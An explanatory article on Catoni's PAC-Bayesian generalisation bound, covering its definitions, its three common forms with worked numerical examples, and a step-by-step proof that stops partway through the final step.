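# Catoni's PAC-Bayesian bound: statement, proof, use and assumptions

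## True risk, empirical risk and distributions over predictors

Catoni's PAC-Bayesian bound, named after the French mathematician Olivier Catoni, is a theorem of statistical learning theory. It uses a learned predictor's error rate on its training data to give an upper limit on its error rate on new data. The limit holds with a probability that the user chooses in advance, such as 99%. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. "Bayesian" refers to a prior and a posterior distribution over predictors, although the theorem does not require Bayes' rule.

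### Loss and risk

The setting is supervised learning. A sample consists of n examples, each a pair of an input X and a label Y, such as a photograph and the name of the object in it. The pairs are independent and follow the same unknown distribution, and future pairs will follow it too. A predictor is a function from inputs to labels, and θ denotes the parameters that specify it, such as the weights of a neural network.

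A loss function assigns a number to each prediction according to how bad it is, given the true label. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Other losses treat some mistakes as worse than others. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm, where a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade. Dividing such losses by the largest possible loss puts them between 0 and 1, and all losses here lie in that range until the discussion of unbounded losses.

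The true risk R(θ) is the expected loss of predictor θ on a new example. The empirical risk r(θ) is its average loss on the n training examples. With the zero-one loss, both are error rates. We can compute r(θ) from the data, but R(θ) depends on the unknown distribution of the examples, so we can only estimate or bound it.

### Why the training error of a chosen predictor is too low

If we fix θ before seeing the data, r(θ) is an unbiased estimate of R(θ), because for that θ a training example is no different from a new one. If we choose θ for its low r(θ), the estimate is no longer unbiased. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. In a large field of poor archers, somebody will probably hit the bull's eye by luck and be picked.

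Another of Seldin's examples shows how far training error can understate true risk. The task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The sample contains n of the 2n students, and the set of predictors contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the ID numbers. Some assignment fits the sample perfectly, so the learner reports a training error of zero. But for the students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total, the chosen assignment is no better than random guessing. Its expected true risk is therefore at least 1/4.

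Catoni (2007) explains in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* that, for each fixed θ, r(θ) is an average of independent terms and its expectation is R(θ). When θ̂ depends on the sample, the terms of r(θ̂) are no longer independent and their average no longer has expectation R(θ̂). We therefore need an argument that controls all the candidates at once, rather than a single one. Calling the data a "test set" doesn't remove the problem. If a researcher tries two methods on it and keeps the better one, they have used it for selection, and the winner's score on it is biased too.

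### Finitely many predictors

Two tools give control over all candidates when there are finitely many of them, and both return in the proof of Catoni's theorem. One is Markov's inequality. For a random quantity X that is never negative, and any a > 0,

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a.

The indicator that equals 1 when X ≥ a and 0 otherwise never exceeds X/a, so taking expectations of both gives the inequality. Setting a = E[X]/ε shows that X is at least E[X]/ε with probability at most ε.

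Markov's inequality is weak on its own. For eight or more heads in ten tosses of a fair coin, it gives a bound of 0.625, while the true probability is about 0.055. It gets much stronger when applied to exp(tX) instead of X. The expectation E[exp(tX)] is called the exponential moment of X. Because exp(tX) grows so fast, a modest exponential moment means that large values of X are unlikely. In the coin example, taking t = ln 4 lowers the bound to 0.146.

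For losses between 0 and 1, a lemma of Wassily Hoeffding supplies the exponential moment of the gap between true and empirical risk. For every fixed θ and every t > 0,

E exp(tn[R(θ) − r(θ)]) ≤ exp(nt²/8).

By Markov's inequality, the probability that R(θ) − r(θ) exceeds s is then at most exp(nt²/8 − nts). This bound is smallest at t = 4s, where it equals exp(−2ns²). Setting it equal to ε and solving for s shows that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the true risk of a single predictor chosen without using the data exceeds its empirical risk by at most √(ln(1/ε)/(2n)). For n = 1000 and ε = 0.05, this is about 0.039.

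The other tool is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With M predictors the probability that any of them has a gap above s is at most M exp(−2ns²). Solving again for s, with probability at least 1 − ε every one of the M predictors satisfies

R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + √(ln(M/ε)/(2n)).

Since the bound holds for all M predictors simultaneously, it holds for the one the learner picks, however the learner picks it. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, uses M = 100, n = 1000 and ε = 0.05. This gives ln(100/0.05) = 7.6, so the bound on the gap between true and empirical risk is √(7.6/2000), about 0.062. If the best of the hundred classifiers errs on 26% of the sample, its true error rate is below 32.2%, with probability at least 95%.

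The gap grows slowly with the number of candidates M. Having a million candidates instead of a hundred raises it from 0.062 to 0.092. Still, M can easily be too large. Alquier considers a small network with 100 hidden units whose weights are all +1 or −1, and which takes images of 100 × 100 pixels as input. There are 2 to the power 1,000,100 such networks, and with n = 10,000 the formula gives a gap of about 5.9 (Alquier prints 13.58, apparently a slip). An error rate can never exceed 1, so this bound adds nothing to what is known without data. Such bounds are called vacuous. If the weights are real numbers, M is infinite and the formula gives no finite bound.

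### What takes the place of ln M

The union bound splits the error probability ε equally among the M predictors, but the split can also be unequal. Let π(θ) be the fraction of ε assigned to predictor θ, with the fractions summing to 1. The same argument then gives each predictor its own gap, √(ln(1/(π(θ)ε))/(2n)). Suppose that one of the hundred predictors gets half of ε and the other 99 share the rest equally. The gap for that predictor falls from 0.062 to 0.043, and the gap for each of the others rises only to 0.064. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, interprets ln(1/π(θ)) as a description length, so the predictors that the user expected to do well have short descriptions.

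The distribution π is the prior. The user has to fix it without looking at the data on which the bound is computed. Otherwise the shares depend on the sample and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies. Apart from this, the prior can be any distribution, and it doesn't have to be true or even express a belief. A prior that favours the wrong predictors makes the bound loose but leaves it valid.

This works for an infinite list of predictors but not for a continuum, because under a prior with a density each single θ has probability zero, and ln(1/0) is infinite. In the PAC-Bayesian approach, the learner chooses a posterior ρ rather than a single predictor. The posterior is a distribution over predictors that may depend on the data in any way. Bayes' rule is one way to get ρ from π, but the bounds do not require it, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) also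 notes. ρ(R) and ρ(r) are the usual shorthand for the true and empirical risks averaged over predictors drawn from ρ.

In place of ln M there now stands the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the prior to the posterior:

KL(ρ‖π) = the average over θ drawn from ρ of ln(ρ(θ)/π(θ)),

where for continuous distributions ρ(θ) and π(θ) are densities. It is never negative, it is zero only when ρ = π, and it is infinite if ρ puts weight where π has none. It also doesn't depend on the coordinates in which one writes the predictors, since a change of coordinates alters both densities by the same factor.

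Suppose the prior is uniform over the same hundred predictors. If ρ puts all its weight on one of them, the average has a single term, ln(1/(1/100)) = ln 100 = 4.6. This is the ln M of the union bound, so the older result is a special case. If ten of the predictors do equally well on the sample and ρ spreads its weight evenly over them, the divergence is ln 10 = 2.3. Seldin describes the smaller divergence as a reward for not selecting where the data give no reason to select.

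For a continuous case, let θ be a single real number, the prior a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the posterior a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. Then

KL(ρ‖π) = m²/(2σ²) + ½[s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²)].

With σ = 1, moving the mean to m = 1 without changing the width gives a divergence of 0.5. Also narrowing the posterior to s = 0.1 raises it to 2.31, and s = 0.01 raises it to 4.61. Each further tenfold narrowing adds about 2.3, without limit, so a posterior concentrated on a single value of θ has infinite divergence from any Gaussian prior. A wide posterior keeps the divergence small, but it also includes predictors that fit badly, which raises ρ(r). Much of the practical work with these bounds is finding a good compromise between the divergence and ρ(r). The divergences of independent parameters add up, so a network with a million weights, each with m = 1 and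 s = 0.1, has a divergence of 2.3 million.

The divergence always appears together with ln(1/ε), which accounts for the confidence level. Their sum, A = KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/ε), is the complexity term. For the point mass among a hundred predictors at ε = 0.05, it equals 4.6 + 3.0 = 7.6, the same number as before. Seldin contrasts this approach, in which complexity depends on the ρ actually chosen, with the older theory of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which measures the richness of the whole set of predictors.

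### Random draws, averages and votes

A PAC-Bayesian bound limits ρ(R), the risk of a randomised predictor that draws a fresh θ from ρ for every new input and answers with that θ. Few deployed systems work like this, and a limit on ρ(R) does not limit the risk of each θ in the support of ρ. Markov's inequality gives a rough idea of the spread. If ρ(R) is at most 0.1, then a θ drawn from ρ has a true risk of 0.2 or more with probability at most one half. Alquier also proves a variant for a single θ that is drawn once from ρ and used for every input. In this variant, the logarithm of the density of ρ relative to π at that θ replaces its average under ρ, which is the KL divergence.

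One often prefers to average the predictions under ρ rather than draw one of them. If the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared loss is, then by Jensen's inequality the loss of the average prediction is at most the average of the losses. The risk of the averaged predictor is therefore at most ρ(R), so any upper bound on ρ(R) also applies to it. Under squared loss, the improvement equals the variance of the predictions under ρ, averaged over new inputs. For example, if two predictors answer 0 and 2 when the truth is 1, each has a squared loss of 1, while their average has a loss of 0.

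The zero-one loss isn't convex, and classifiers are usually combined by majority vote. Laviolette, in *La théorie PAC-Bayes en apprentissage supervisé*, points out that the PAC-Bayes approach does not bound the vote directly. An indirect argument shows that the vote errs at most twice as often as the randomised predictor. The vote can err on an example only if predictors holding at least half of the weight of ρ err on it. The expected weight of the predictors that err on a random example is ρ(R), so by Markov's inequality this weight reaches one half with probability at most 2ρ(R).

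The factor of 2 can't be lowered without further assumptions. If predictors with 51% of the weight all fail on the same fifth of the examples and the others never fail, then ρ(R) is 0.102 and the vote errs at a rate of 0.2. In practice the vote tends to do better than the random draw, because errors partly cancel. For example, three equally weighted predictors that each fail on a different fifth of the examples have ρ(R) = 0.2, but their vote is always right. Still, a bound on ρ(R) alone guarantees only that the vote's risk is at most twice that bound, which is vacuous once the bound reaches one half.

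### From McAllester to Catoni

John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997. The first PAC-Bayes bounds proper appeared a year later in McAllester's COLT conference paper, *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998), which included the bound with unequal shares for countable sets of predictors. The journal version, published under the same title in 1999, covered an arbitrary prior on an arbitrary set. Alquier credits another conference paper from that year, McAllester's *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999), with the first bound of the now familiar kind for general sets, with the KL divergence under a square root.

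*PAC-Bayesian Generalisation Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Seeger, 2002) gave a much simpler proof by convex duality and applied the theorem to Gaussian processes, a family of Bayesian classifiers. The sharper inequality that compares ρ(r) and ρ(R) as the biases of two coins is also named after Seeger.

Catoni came to the subject from mathematical statistics, with tools from statistical mechanics. The version of his bound that Alquier's tutorial teaches first goes back to a 2003 preprint. *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning* (Catoni, 2006) extended that work. Most later papers use "Catoni's bound" to mean the tighter version in his demanding 2007 monograph, subtitled *The Thermodynamics of Statistical Learning*. Alquier, a former doctoral student of Catoni's, complained in 2021 that researchers were still ignoring many of the book's techniques, and reported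 having to reject submissions that re-proved known results. Catoni advised practitioners to try the simplest bounds first, because the sophisticated ones behave better on large samples but have looser constants on small ones.

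## What Catoni's theorem says, term by term

Hoeffding's lemma gives the same bound for all losses between 0 and 1. The loss of a predictor that errs on 2% of examples hardly varies, yet the lemma allows for as much random variation as it would for a predictor that errs half the time. Theorem 1.2.6 of Catoni's 2007 monograph avoids this looseness by using the exact exponential moment of the zero-one loss. The resulting formula is harder to work with than Hoeffding's and uses a function that Catoni writes as Φ.

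### The function Φ

The zero-one loss of a predictor with true risk p is a coin flip: it equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. For any a > 0, the expectation of exp(−aX) for such a flip X is 1 − p[1 − exp(−a)]. Taking the logarithm and dividing by −a gives

Φ_a(p) = −(1/a) ln(1 − p[1 − exp(−a)]).

A constant loss of Φ_a(p) would therefore have the same exponential moment as the coin flip. Φ_a(p) rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. Between these endpoints it is less than p, and the gap grows with a. For example, Φ_a(0.274) is 0.234 for a = 0.427 and 0.135 for a = 2. As a goes to 0, Φ_a(p) approaches p.

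Since Φ_a is increasing, it has an inverse,

Φ_a⁻¹(q) = [1 − exp(−aq)] / [1 − exp(−a)],

which turns 0.234 back into 0.274 when a = 0.427. In the theorem, a is λ/n and q is the empirical risk plus a penalty for complexity. The inverse converts q into a limit on the true risk.

Before adopting this function, earlier versions of Catoni's work used a Bernstein bound, which approximates the exponential moment using the variance. By the 2006 preprint, Catoni had dropped the approximation, remarking that the exact moment gave simpler and tighter results.

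### The statement and the order of choices

Fix a prior π, a number λ > 0 and an error probability ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε over the draw of the n examples, every posterior ρ satisfies

ρ(R) ≤ Φ⁻¹(ρ(r) + A/λ) = [1 − exp(−(λρ(r) + A)/n)] / [1 − exp(−λ/n)],

where Φ⁻¹ has a = λ/n, and A = KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/ε) as before. This is the exact form. Because 1 − exp(−x) never exceeds x, the numerator is at most (λρ(r) + A)/n. Replacing it by that larger quantity gives the linearised form, which Catoni states in the same theorem:

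ρ(R) ≤ λ / (n[1 − exp(−λ/n)]) × [ρ(r) + A/λ].

The user must choose π, λ and ε before seeing the data, but may choose ρ afterwards. The theorem has the form "for every λ, P(for every ρ, the inequality holds) ≥ 1 − ε", with ρ inside the probability and λ outside it. For given π, λ and ε, the samples on which the inequality holds for every posterior ρ have total probability at least 1 − ε. On any other sample, it fails for at least one posterior. The user's later choice of ρ does not affect which samples these are.

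A researcher may therefore compute the bound for fifty posteriors and report the lowest value without any correction. Choosing the lowest bound over fifty values of λ does require a correction. Each λ has its own set of bad samples, with probability up to ε, so the lowest of the fifty bounds could fail with probability up to 50ε. Tuning λ on the data therefore requires a somewhat larger A.

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) make heavy use of the freedom to choose ρ. They fine-tune guard models, which are language models that judge whether a prompt or another model's answer is safe, and then bound the guard models' risk using the same data. They may choose the type of fine-tuning and the numerical precision after seeing the results, as long as the complexity term includes the few bits needed to record the choice. They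 also note that λ in the standard Catoni bound must not depend on the data.

The probability 1 − ε is taken over the random draw of the sample. For any particular sample, the inequality is either true or false, and one cannot tell which from the theorem. Someone who applied the theorem with ε = 0.01 to many independent samples could expect the inequality to fail on at most about one in a hundred of them.

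### What each term does

In the running example, n = 1000, ρ(r) = 0.2, KL = 10 and ε = 0.01. The complexity term is A = 10 + 4.6 = 14.6. At λ = 427, adding A/λ = 0.034 to the empirical risk gives 0.234, and applying Φ⁻¹ raises this to 0.274. So with probability at least 99%, the randomised predictor errs on at most 27.4% of new examples.

Near these values, raising the training error ρ(r) by one percentage point raises the bound by about 1.1 points.

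The divergence grows as ρ moves away from π or narrows. In the example, each unit adds about 0.0026 to the bound, so increasing the divergence from 10 to 20 raises the bound from 0.274 to 0.300. Its effect depends on its size relative to n. At KL = 1000, one unit per training example, even the best λ gives a bound of 0.84.

Lamb and colleagues use a prior based on description length, which halves a predictor's weight for each additional bit needed to write it down. A point mass on that predictor then has a divergence of about ln 2 = 0.69 per bit. For one small adaptation of a 32-layer guard model, the trained weights take 64 bits, but the scaling factors needed to decode them take another 512. Sharing one scaling factor across all the layers reduces the total from 576 bits to 80. By their formula, which adds a few bits to mark the length of the code, the upper limit on the divergence falls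 from about 410 to about 63.

The term ln(1/ε) is a logarithm, so it grows slowly as ε shrinks, from 4.6 at ε = 0.01 to 13.8 at one in a million. Making the bound ten thousand times less likely to fail therefore adds 9.2 to this term, slightly less than the divergence of 10 in the example, and raises the bound to 0.298. When the divergence is in the thousands, as it easily is for neural networks, the confidence level hardly affects the bound.

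The parameter λ sets the weight of training error relative to complexity, because the two enter the exact form only through the sum λρ(r) + A. At λ = 427, lowering a posterior's training error by one percentage point offsets an increase of 4.27 in its divergence. A larger λ shrinks the complexity term A/λ but increases the correction by Φ⁻¹. At λ = 100, A/λ adds 0.146 and Φ⁻¹ adds only 0.011. At λ = 1000, they add 0.015 and 0.091. The best λ lies between these two values.

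The exact form is informative only when the bound is below 1. Since Φ⁻¹(1) = 1, this happens exactly when ρ(r) + A/λ < 1, or equivalently when λ > A/(1 − ρ(r)). In the example, that threshold is about 18.

### The original assumptions

Catoni assumes that the examples are independent, but they need not have the same distribution. If they differ, R(θ) is the average of the predictor's error probabilities under the n examples' distributions. Suppose that 600 photographs come from a daytime camera and 400 from a nighttime camera, and that a predictor errs on 10% of daytime photographs and 35% of nighttime ones. Its true risk is then 20%. The theorem bounds this average, but gives no separate bound for the nighttime camera or for a future in which most photographs are taken at night.

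The theorem does require the examples to be independent. If someone copies each of 100 photographs ten times, the sample has 1000 entries, but using n = 1000 in the formula is wrong because only 100 of them are independent. Neighbouring frames of a video are also dependent, though less strongly than exact copies.

The monograph treats classification with the zero-one loss. The labels may come from an expert who makes mistakes, so the true risk measures how often a predictor disagrees with the expert, which may differ from how often it is wrong. The theorem places no condition on the predictors or on the algorithm that finds ρ.

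The exact form also holds for any loss between 0 and 1. For x in that range, exp(−ax) is at most 1 − x + x·exp(−a), because exp(−ax) is convex and so lies below its chord. The exponential moment of such a loss is therefore at most that of a loss that is always 0 or 1 and has the same mean. Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* proves general exponential moment inequalities for averages of variables between 0 and 1. Lamb and colleagues need this extension for the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and a label of 0 or 1.

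Theorem 1.2.6 is for losses between 0 and 1, so it doesn't need a sub-Gaussian assumption, which is the assumption that large losses are as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. A paper that states "Catoni's bound" for sub-Gaussian losses is using a different result, which allows losses with no upper limit.

### Three inequalities under one name

Besides the exact and the linearised form, papers also use the name "Catoni's bound" for the older inequality from the 2003 preprint, which Alquier proves with Hoeffding's lemma:

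ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + λ/(8n) + A/λ.

This is the Hoeffding form, and the same conditions on λ, π and ρ apply. For losses between 0 and C, the middle term becomes λC²/(8n).

The formula usually shows which of the three forms a paper uses. The Hoeffding form adds a term λ/(8n) to the empirical risk. The other two have 1 − exp(−λ/n) in the denominator. The exact form also has an exponential in the numerator, while the linearised form multiplies the empirical risk by a factor. The symbol Φ⁻¹ also indicates the exact form, as in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026).

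Some authors write c for λ/n, which turns A/λ into A/(cn). *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity* (2024) does this. If a paper gives only numbers, one can put its n, λ, ρ(r), KL and ε into each formula to see which reproduces the reported bound.

Another variant adds an infimum over λ to the right-hand side of the exact form. Lamb and colleagues use it with ln((2 + √(2n))/ε) in place of ln(1/ε). The larger logarithm allows the inequality to hold for all λ at once. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) derives such a strengthened version from Seeger's bound. If a bound has an infimum over λ but keeps the plain ln(1/ε), the author may have tuned λ on the data without correcting for it.

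For a fixed λ, the Gibbs posterior minimises all three forms of the bound, because each is an increasing function of ρ(r) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ. The forms differ only in the value of the guarantee for that posterior.

That number depends on the constants, which should come from Catoni's monograph. At least one online copy of Alquier's tutorial has a sign error in the linearised form, equation 3.3, where the factor reads λ/(n[1 − exp(λ/n)]). The exponent should be −λ/n. Without the minus sign, the factor is negative for every positive λ. In the running example at λ = 360, it would give an impossible upper bound of −0.20 on the error rate, but the mistake could go unnoticed for a long time in a derivation without numbers.

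### The three forms in the running example

The following table gives the three bounds for n = 1000, ρ(r) = 0.2, KL = 10 and ε = 0.01.

| λ | Exact form | Linearised form | Hoeffding form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3574 | 0.3636 | 0.3586 |
| 342 | 0.2750 | 0.2866 | 0.2855 |
| 360 | 0.2744 | 0.2865 | 0.2856 |
| 427 | 0.2738 | 0.2878 | 0.2876 |
| 1000 | 0.3055 | 0.3395 | 0.3396 |

The Hoeffding form is smallest at λ = 342, where it gives 0.2855, and the linearised form is smallest near λ = 360, where it gives 0.2865. The value λ = 427 comes from Catoni's approximate formula for the best λ in the exact form. The exact form is smallest near λ = 411, but the bound there is less than 0.0001 below its value at 427. Each of these values of λ depends on ρ(r) or on the divergence, which a user seldom knows in advance, so the figures show what each form can achieve when λ is chosen well, through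 luck or good information.

At any given λ, the exact bound is never larger than the linearised or the Hoeffding bound, and either of those two can be the smaller. The linearised and Hoeffding bounds are close in this example, but they differ more when the training error is low. With ρ(r) = 0.02 and everything else unchanged, the best exact bound is 0.054, the best linearised bound is 0.055, and the best Hoeffding bound is 0.105, almost twice the exact one.

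The factor in front of the linearised form explains much of this. Catoni notes that it lies between 1 and 1/(1 − λ/(2n)), so it is close to 1 when λ is much smaller than n. At λ = 360 it is 1.19, which adds almost four percentage points to a training error of 0.2 but less than half a point to a training error of 0.02. The Hoeffding form adds λ/(8n) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points, in both cases.

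Catoni illustrates the theory with a simpler case, a single predictor fixed before seeing the data. The divergence is then zero, so A = ln(1/ε) = 4.6 for ε = 0.01. With n = 1000 and r(θ) = 0.2, the exact form gives R(θ) ≤ 0.2402 at λ = 234. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.248 for the same data. In the running example, a divergence of 10 raises the bound from 0.240 to 0.274.

For a single predictor, the user may also minimise the bound over λ after seeing the data, without adding a correction. The λ at which the inequality is hardest to satisfy depends only on n, ε and R(θ), and R(θ), though unknown, does not vary from sample to sample. If the inequality holds at that λ, it holds at every other. This argument fails when the posterior depends on the data, because ρ(R) then varies with the sample.

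### The bound in expectation

Theorem 1.2.1 is the companion statement about averages over samples. Let E denote the average over the draw of the sample, and let ρ be any rule that assigns a posterior to each sample. For every fixed λ > 0,

E[ρ(R)] ≤ [1 − exp(−E[λρ(r) + KL(ρ‖π)]/n)] / [1 − exp(−λ/n)].

The bound in expectation has no ε, so the ln(1/ε) term disappears and the bound is lower. For an average empirical risk of 0.2, an average divergence of 10 and n = 1000, it is just under 0.2604, compared with 0.274 for the bound that holds with 99% probability.

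The right-hand side contains averages over samples, which a user with one sample cannot compute. The theorem's linearised version goes some way towards solving this. It shows that the quantity

λ / (n[1 − exp(−λ/n)]) × [ρ(r) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ],

which one can compute from a single sample, has an expectation at least as large as that of ρ(R). Catoni calls it an unbiased empirical bound and warns against treating it as a guarantee. Suppose that the true risk is always 0.3, and that the computed quantity is 0.25 on nine samples out of ten and 0.8 on the tenth. Its average is 0.305, so the ordering of the averages is right, yet nine users out of ten see a number that is too low.

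The result is still useful for studying a learning method over many repetitions, and it shortens proofs about convergence rates. Catoni also takes it as a hint of how far practitioners could lower the constants in the stricter bound while staying fairly close to the theory. Alquier gives the Hoeffding counterpart, E[ρ(R)] ≤ E[ρ(r) + λ/(8n) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ], and acknowledges that it is no longer a PAC bound in the proper sense. Alexandre Tsybakov suggested calling it EAC-Bayes, for "expectedly approximately correct", but the name did not catch on.

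### The bound for a single draw

Theorem 1.2.7 is the exact form for a user who draws one θ̂ from ρ and keeps it. For every fixed λ > 0 and every rule ρ, with probability at least 1 − ε over both the sample and the draw,

R(θ̂) ≤ Φ⁻¹(r(θ̂) + [ln(ρ(θ̂)/π(θ̂)) + ln(1/ε)]/λ),

again with a = λ/n. The user needs only the empirical risk of one predictor and the density ratio at that one point. Computing ρ(r) for Theorem 1.2.6 can require running many sampled predictors on the whole data set, which is expensive for large models.

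The penalty now varies with the draw. In the earlier Gaussian example with σ = 1, m = 1 and s = 0.1, the divergence is 2.31, while the log ratio is 2.80 for a draw at 1 and 0.62 for a draw at 0.8.

With the Gibbs posterior, this variation cancels out. Its density relative to the prior is exp(−λr(θ)) divided by a constant Z, the average of exp(−λr(θ)) under the prior. Hence r(θ) plus 1/λ times the log ratio equals −(ln Z)/λ for every θ. Theorems 1.2.6 and 1.2.7 then give the same numerical bound, one on the average risk ρ(R) and the other on the risk of the drawn predictor.

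The two guarantees still differ, because the error probability in Theorem 1.2.7 covers the sample and the draw together. On some samples, most draws may violate the bound. Markov's inequality limits how common such samples are. At ε = 0.01, on at least 90% of samples, the bound holds for at least 90% of draws.

Theorem 1.2.7 also doesn't give a single event on which the bound holds for every ρ. It applies to one procedure at a time, although the procedure may use the data in any way, including to choose among candidate posteriors before drawing θ̂. It no longer applies if the user draws twenty predictors and keeps the one with the lowest bound, because that predictor doesn't follow the distribution ρ whose density went into the formula. If the set of predictors is finite or countable, Theorem 1.2.6 avoids this problem. Applied to point masses, it bounds the risk of every predictor at once,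 so the user can choose freely among them and deploy one without randomness. Lamb and colleagues certify their judges this way, using the variant that holds for all λ.

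## How the bound is derived

The proof of Theorem 1.2.6 has five steps, starting from one predictor, fixed before anyone sees the data, and ending with a statement about all posteriors at once. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) describe most of these steps as the common structure of PAC-Bayes proofs, which Germain and colleagues had turned into one general theorem. Below, λ is a fixed positive number, Φ has a = λ/n, and the loss is the zero-one loss throughout the five steps.

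### Step 1: one fixed predictor

Fix θ. Its empirical risk r(θ) is the average of n coin flips, each equal to 1 with probability R(θ). Because the flips are independent, the expectation of the product of the n factors exp(−λXᵢ/n) is the product of their expectations:

E exp(−λr(θ)) = (1 − R(θ)[1 − exp(−λ/n)])ⁿ = exp(−λΦ(R(θ))).

The second equality is just the definition of Φ. Multiplying both sides by exp(λΦ(R(θ))), which is a constant, gives Catoni's Lemma 1.1.1:

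E exp(λ[Φ(R(θ)) − r(θ)]) ≤ 1.

The two sides are equal if all the examples follow the same distribution. The inequality is needed for examples with different distributions, where the factors of the product are unequal. Because the logarithm is concave, replacing each factor by their average can only make the product larger. For the earlier daytime and nighttime cameras (600 photographs with an error rate of 10%, 400 with 35%) and λ = 427, the left-hand side is about 0.35.

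Independence matters far more. For the sample of 100 photographs copied ten times each and a predictor with a true risk of 0.2, setting n = 1000 and λ = 427 makes the left-hand side about e⁵⁰ instead of 1. No later step corrects this error.

U(θ) denotes λ[Φ(R(θ)) − r(θ)]. It is large when the training error of θ is far below its true risk, which is the event a bound has to control.

### Step 2: the average over the prior

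Lemma 1.1.1 holds for each θ separately, so it also holds on average over θ drawn from the prior. Writing π[·] for that average, we have π[E exp(U)] ≤ 1. Fubini's theorem lets us swap two averages of a non-negative quantity, and so

E π[exp(U)] ≤ 1.

Inside the outer average there is now a single random number, π[exp(U)], which depends on the sample and on nothing else.

The swap requires a prior that does not depend on the sample, as a small case shows. Suppose the labels are tosses of a fair coin. Predictor A always answers "heads" and predictor B always answers "tails", so both have a true risk of 1/2, and exactly one of them errs on each example. Let n = 2, give each predictor a prior weight of 1/2, and choose λ = 2 ln 2, so that exp(−λ/n) = 1/2. Then exp(U) is 16/9 for a predictor with no errors, 8/9 for one error and 4/9 for two.

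| Sample | Probability | exp(U) for A | exp(U) for B | Prior average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1/4 | 1.778 | 0.444 | 1.111 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Two tails | 1/4 | 0.444 | 1.778 | 1.111 |
| Average over samples | | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The columns for A and B average to 1 by step 1, and the last column does so by step 2. Suppose instead that the user sees the sample before choosing the prior, then puts all the prior weight on whichever predictor made fewer errors. The last column becomes 1.778, 0.889 and 1.778, with an average of 1.333. Each predictor still satisfies Lemma 1.1.1, but the weights now depend on the sample and favor the predictor with the larger exp(U) on that sample.

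### Step 3: from the prior to every posterior

The user wants to do exactly this kind of selection, through ρ. The tool that makes it legitimate is a formula for the logarithm of an exponential average. Alquier traces it to Solomon Kullback for finite sets and to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan in general. For every bounded function h of θ,

ln π[exp(h)] = the largest value, over all distributions ρ, of ρ(h) − KL(ρ‖π).

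To prove it, let π_h be the distribution whose density relative to π is exp(h)/π[exp(h)]. Writing out the definition of the divergence gives

KL(ρ‖π_h) = KL(ρ‖π) − ρ(h) + ln π[exp(h)].

The left-hand side is never negative, so ρ(h) − KL(ρ‖π) never exceeds ln π[exp(h)]. It is zero when ρ = π_h, so that choice attains the maximum. (With h = −λr, the maximiser is the Gibbs posterior.)

We apply the formula to h = U, one sample at a time. For the sample with two heads, the prior average of exp(U) was 1.111, and its logarithm is 0.105. The next table compares this logarithm with the values various posteriors give on the same sample.

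| Weight of ρ on A | ρ(U) | KL(ρ‖π) | ρ(U) − KL(ρ‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.811 | 0.693 | −1.504 |
| 0.5 | −0.118 | 0 | −0.118 |
| 0.8 | 0.298 | 0.193 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.693 | −0.118 |

If the posterior equals the prior, the KL divergence is zero and ρ(U) minus the divergence is −0.118. Moving all the weight to A, which made no errors, raises both ρ(U) and the divergence by 0.693, so the difference is still −0.118. The difference is largest when A has a weight of 0.8, which puts the two weights in the ratio of 1.778 to 0.444 from the first table. It is then 0.105, which is exactly the logarithm of the prior average.

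Substituting the formula into the result of step 2 gives

E exp(max over ρ of {ρ(U) − KL(ρ‖π)}) ≤ 1.

The maximum is strictly a supremum, but the difference does not affect what follows. It is taken inside the expectation, so the inequality holds even for a user who sees the sample and then picks the worst possible ρ. This step makes no assumption about the data. Seldin stresses that the formula is not probabilistic. On each sample, it relates all the posteriors to one number that does not depend on ρ.

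### Step 4: from the average of Φ to Φ of the average

Written out, ρ(U) is λ[ρ(Φ(R)) − ρ(r)]. It contains the average of Φ(R(θ)) under ρ, while the theorem concerns the average risk ρ(R). Φ is convex for positive λ, because it is minus the logarithm of a linear function, divided by a positive constant. By Jensen's inequality, Φ(ρ(R)) ≤ ρ(Φ(R)). Putting the smaller quantity into the exponent keeps the expectation at most 1:

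E exp(max over ρ of {λ[Φ(ρ(R)) − ρ(r)] − KL(ρ‖π)}) ≤ 1.

This is Catoni's Theorem 1.1.4. The loss from Jensen's inequality is zero when all the predictors under ρ have the same true risk, as in the coin-tossing example, and is usually small otherwise. For example, for two equally weighted predictors with true risks 0.1 and 0.4, and λ/n = 0.427, the average of Φ is 0.217 and Φ of the average is 0.213.

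### Step 5: from an expectation to a probability

Let S be the maximum in the last display. Since exp(S) is never negative and has an expectation of at most 1, Markov's inequality shows that it reaches 1/ε with probability at most ε. So with probability at least 1 − ε, S is below ln(1/ε), which means that every posterior satisfies

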